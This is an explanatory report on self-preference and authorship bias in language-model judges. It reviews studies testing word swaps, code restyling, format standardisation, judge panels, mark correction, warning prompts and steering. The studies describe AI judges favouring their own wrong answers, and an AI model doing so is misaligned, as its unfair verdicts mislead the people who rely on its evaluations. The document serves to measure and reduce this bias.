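The researchers used 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and gave a short reason. The same models then judged unlabelled pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and verdicts that changed with the order were dropped. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer over another model's in 73% of comparisons, although its answer was correct in only 66%.

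Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. For instance, "the text suggests that the captain hid the map" might become "the text implies that the captain concealed the map". The rival's answer stayed the same.

All five judges became more accurate in the cases where their own answer was wrong. The researchers then tested four more judges, with these results:

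| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are useful but small. After the swap, three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

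Mahbub and Feng attribute the gains to weaker self-recognition. When a judge's answer was wrong, recognising it correlated fairly strongly with preferring it (0.63). Two checks make it unlikely that the swap worked by making the answers worse. The judges changed their verdicts much less when the same swap affected two other models' answers. Thirty people also compared 500 altered answers with the originals and found no difference in quality.

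Mistral's result is harder to explain. It gained the most accuracy, but before the swap it had picked out its own answer only 8.3% of the time, far below chance, and the swap lowered that by about one percentage point. Replacing a word also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the judges may have favoured the altered answers less because those were less familiar.

A swap that makes judges less likely to choose their own answer can also lower accuracy when that answer is right. Across cases where the judge's own answer was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. The average change was +0.8 percentage points, with a range from −2.8 for DeepSeek-V3 to +5.35 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mahbub and Feng leave open what happens when both answers are altered, which would be necessary in a pipeline with no record of which answer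 was the judge's.

### When rewriting makes the bias worse

Changing two words helps a little, but a complete rewrite made the bias worse in Mahbub and Feng's experiment. They had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and were more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong.

The researchers think the judge could no longer compare styles, so it chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. Rewording the answers cannot remove this preference, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct.

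To compare the influence of style with that of agreement, the researchers had the judge write a reason for the rival's correct option and the rival write one for the judge's wrong option. The three larger models, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, then chose the correct option more often, so their own wording could draw them away from their original answer. The two smaller models became less accurate, perhaps because the rival wrote a better case for the wrong option than they had written themselves.

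In Li and colleagues' study of students and teachers, rewriting the answers in a different style roughly halved one measure of bias. Having a third model rewrite both answers in a neutral style might therefore work better than having the judge do it, but neither study compared the two. A rewrite can also introduce mistakes or correct them, so someone has to check that the meaning stays the same.

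That check is easier with code. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder restyle programs written by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example by changing a step-by-step loop into a more compact expression. They discarded the 2% of programs whose output changed. The two Llama models then judged their own faulty programs against correct ones by six other models. Averaged over the six, accuracy rose from 25% to 30% for Llama 3.1 and from 32% to 48% for Llama 3.3.

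Some of these figures are based on very few programs. One of Llama 3.3's gains, from 66.7% to 83.3%, could come from one extra correct verdict out of six. Recognition again does not explain every gain. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while the share of its own programs that it recognised stayed at about 14%.

Roytburg and colleagues also applied their control, which swaps in another model's wrong answer, to this reading test. Llama-4-Scout favoured its own wrong answers, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did not. This fits Mahbub and Feng's observation that only their larger models had harmful self-preference. However, most of Scout's votes for its own wrong answers had another cause, such as difficulty with the question. Repeating the control after the word swap would show whether the swap reduces Scout's remaining preference or only makes an uncertain judge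 choose differently.

Formatting is the easiest part of style to standardise. In a 2026 paper, also called *Judging the Judges* but unrelated to the study of training rewards, Soumik had five language models compare the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for prose by between 10 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four models other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

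Models format their answers differently, so a judge's preference for markdown can look like a preference for a particular author. Converting every answer to plain text would remove the advantage markdown gives, along with a clue to which model wrote the answer. Soumik recommends standardising the format, but didn't test whether this reduces authorship bias.

### Repeating the audit

After making these changes, the developer should audit the whole pipeline again. *Review the Code, Not the Story* recommends rerunning some reviews with invented metadata. For the discount patch, that means submitting it under several made-up accounts.

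The developer can start by comparing the cleaned inputs, without calling the judge. If they match character for character, the account can't affect the verdict. Any difference shows where a name got through. The comparison has to cover everything the judge reads, including any pages it opens itself.

Comparing inputs can't detect stylistic clues to who wrote a patch. To test for those, the developer can ask the judge in a separate conversation which of two patches it wrote. The developer can also use Roytburg and colleagues' control to check whether the judge favours its own work, since it may do so even if it can't identify that work.

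### Guessing the author from the ideas

Even a text in a completely neutral style has a topic and an approach. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether models can identify a paper's author from these alone. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't learn one another's names. For each of more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, a model read only the title and abstract and divided its confidence among five candidates, including the paper's last author.

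Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time when the other four candidates worked on similar topics, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers, given five papers each, managed 11%. The paper describes this as a nearly fourfold advantage for the model, but the people are a poor baseline because they did worse than chance.

Gloire and Mitra also looked at the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the model's confidence. The last column of this table adds how often a random group of the same average size would include the true author:

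| Source of the other four candidates | Average group size | True author in the group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84.1% | 36% |
| Similar topics, found through Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 61.6% | 39% |
| Similar topics, found through OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 56% |

Of the two research paper databases, OpenAlex seems to have found closer matches than Semantic Scholar. With the OpenAlex candidates, the model's groups were no better than random ones by this measure. The model therefore seems to have relied mostly on who works on which topic. It did about equally well whether the true author was the paper's most senior or most junior author, so fame is not the main explanation.

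A judge normally has no list of five candidates, and the study didn't test whether guessing the author changes a verdict. But the candidates may be obvious in a small team. If only Dana works on the checkout page, a judge that knows the team could guess that Dana wrote a patch to the discount code without seeing a name. Howell and colleagues altered titles and abstracts to stop their judge from recognising papers, but a developer can't do the same with a patch, because the judge has to know what the code is for.

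### Several judges and repeated calls

Sometimes the author has to stay visible, for instance because the work discusses its own author. One response is to combine judges from different developers, whose biases may differ. If a judge built on Claude favours Claude's patches by 20 percentage points and two other judges have no preference, the average preference is less than 7 points. Leaving Claude out when its own patch is under review would remove the preference, and Mahbub and Feng recommend doing so.

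A panel can't remove a bias that its members share. Popov's three judges came from different developers, but all lowered their scores for AI-written texts by almost the same amount when the texts had an AI file name, so a panel of the three would have the same bias. DataRobot's *Judging judges*, a company blog post, reports that majority votes of three or five models were no more accurate than a single judge, though this result concerns accuracy in general, not author labels. Soumik cites work by Ma and colleagues in which adding judges amplified some biases.

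Averaging repeated marks from one judge reduces only the random variation. In Popov's pilot, single marks typically varied by 0.536 points. Averaging nine such marks would cut that to 0.536 ÷ √9, or about 0.18, but would not reduce a 0.12-point deduction for an AI name. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated their security tests, 37 of 42 shifts remained statistically significant. The effects of author names on GPT and Claude did not, so averaging may help show that some current judges barely react to a name.

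### Correcting the marks afterwards

A developer can also estimate a label's effect in an audit and subtract it from later marks. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a statistical framework for this kind of analysis that covers judges' biases in general. It uses Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible sizes for each bias, to study the judge while also answering the question the marks were collected for.

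The simplest correction is to add back the average number of points lost under a label, but this works only if the label affects every document equally. It did not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Popov's first study, where the average loss under the name "Claude" was 0.10 points. Adding that back would leave the book extract's mark 0.46 too low and make the exam answer's mark 0.85 too high. These figures are calculated from the audit, not taken from a trial of corrected marks on new documents. The developer would also need a new audit whenever the judge model changed.

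### Telling the judge to ignore the author

The easiest measure is to instruct the judge not to favor its own work, but the evidence that this works is poor. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better, so the researchers could separate the judge's justified votes for itself from its unjustified ones. The researchers then told the judge that evaluators tend to prefer their own work, and that it should choose its own summary only if it was objectively better.

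The warning corrected none of the unjustified votes. According to the published table, it also reversed 88% of the judge's correct votes for the rival and all of its justified votes for itself. It seems unlikely that a judge would change almost every correct vote and no incorrect ones, so those two figures may be the shares of votes that stayed the same. In that case, the warning had little effect.

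Shahriar and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a judge from being swayed by misleading details about code, including false information about its author. They report that standard instructions, such as telling the judge to ignore everything except the code, did not solve the problem. If a program can delete the author's name, there is little reason to leave it in and ask the judge to ignore it.

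### Changing the judge's internal activity

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried to correct the judge from the inside. Like Xu and colleagues, they added a fixed direction to the judge's internal state while it read the summaries, a method called steering. One version of the direction came from averages:

direction = average state in fair verdicts − average state in biased verdicts

For the other version, a program adjusted the direction step by step until the judge became more likely to choose the rival's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. The researchers compared both with fine-tuning, which is further training, here on examples of the better choice. A good method would reverse many of the unjustified votes and few of the others:

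| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged direction, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged direction, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised direction, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

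Three of the four directions corrected 97% of the unjustified votes, but they also reversed many of the correct ones. Suppose the judge voted for itself 100 times, and 30 of those votes were unjustified. The averaged direction with authors hidden would correct about 29 of the unjustified votes and reverse about 61 of the correct ones. Fine-tuning would correct about 15 and reverse about 8, so it is the only method in the table that would fix more of these votes than it spoiled.

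Even the 97% is uncertain, because people who checked the three outside models' majority votes agreed with 80.2% of them overall but only 43.8% in the cases classed as biased. Many of the judgments that steering "corrected" may therefore have been reasonable.

This is one of the few studies to test such methods with author labels, but its labelled prompt was unusual. The prompt told the judge which summary was its own and asked it to consider its own writing preferences, which encourages the bias. The study also tested only one small judge, and customers of closed models can't use steering.

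### Advice for judges in general

Other measures make judges more reliable without dealing with authorship directly. Soumik compared nine of them, and three judges agreed with people significantly more often under a combined method than with a basic prompt. In the combined method, the judge reasons step by step, marks each answer on five criteria and repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the reference verdict:

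| Judge | Ordinary answers, basic prompt | Combined | Deceptive answers, basic prompt | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

In the deceptive pairs, one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, so a tie is always wrong. Swapping the order without the other steps lowered accuracy on these pairs for all five judges. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. The best method therefore depends on both the judge and the material. The comparison didn't include author labels, so it can't show which method would reduce their effect.

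Google's advice from October 2026 has a similar gap. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends marking the same output several times to measure consistency, and comparing the judge with human experts using a statistic that accounts for chance agreement. It also recommends using several judges, some of which mark only one criterion each.

According to the guidance, judges may overrate their own work and that of related models. But a judge with a steady bias towards a label could pass all three checks, because it would give consistent marks, match experts who saw the same labels, and agree with other judges that share the bias. The checks therefore can't replace an audit that changes the author's name.

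This table matches each cue with the most useful measure:

| Cue | Measure | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or metadata | Delete it for every item | In debate, the average gap fell from 0.23 to 0.07 | Names in comments, paths or linked pages |
| Place in the conversation | Fresh context | Better ranking of patches in one study, no clear gain in another | Missing requirements; recognisable style |
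| Wording of the request | Same neutral request for every item | Two wordings differed by about 20 points in flaws caught | A hint about the author in the request |
| Style | Swap a few words, restyle code, standardise formatting | Word swaps added 3 to 7 points of accuracy for four judges when their own answer was wrong | The judge favours answers it agrees with |
| Topic and ideas | No reliable measure | A model picked the author from five candidates 42% of the time | Authors are easy to guess in small teams |
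| Author who must stay visible | Panel without the author's own model | Calculated, not tested on author labels | Biases that all the judges share |
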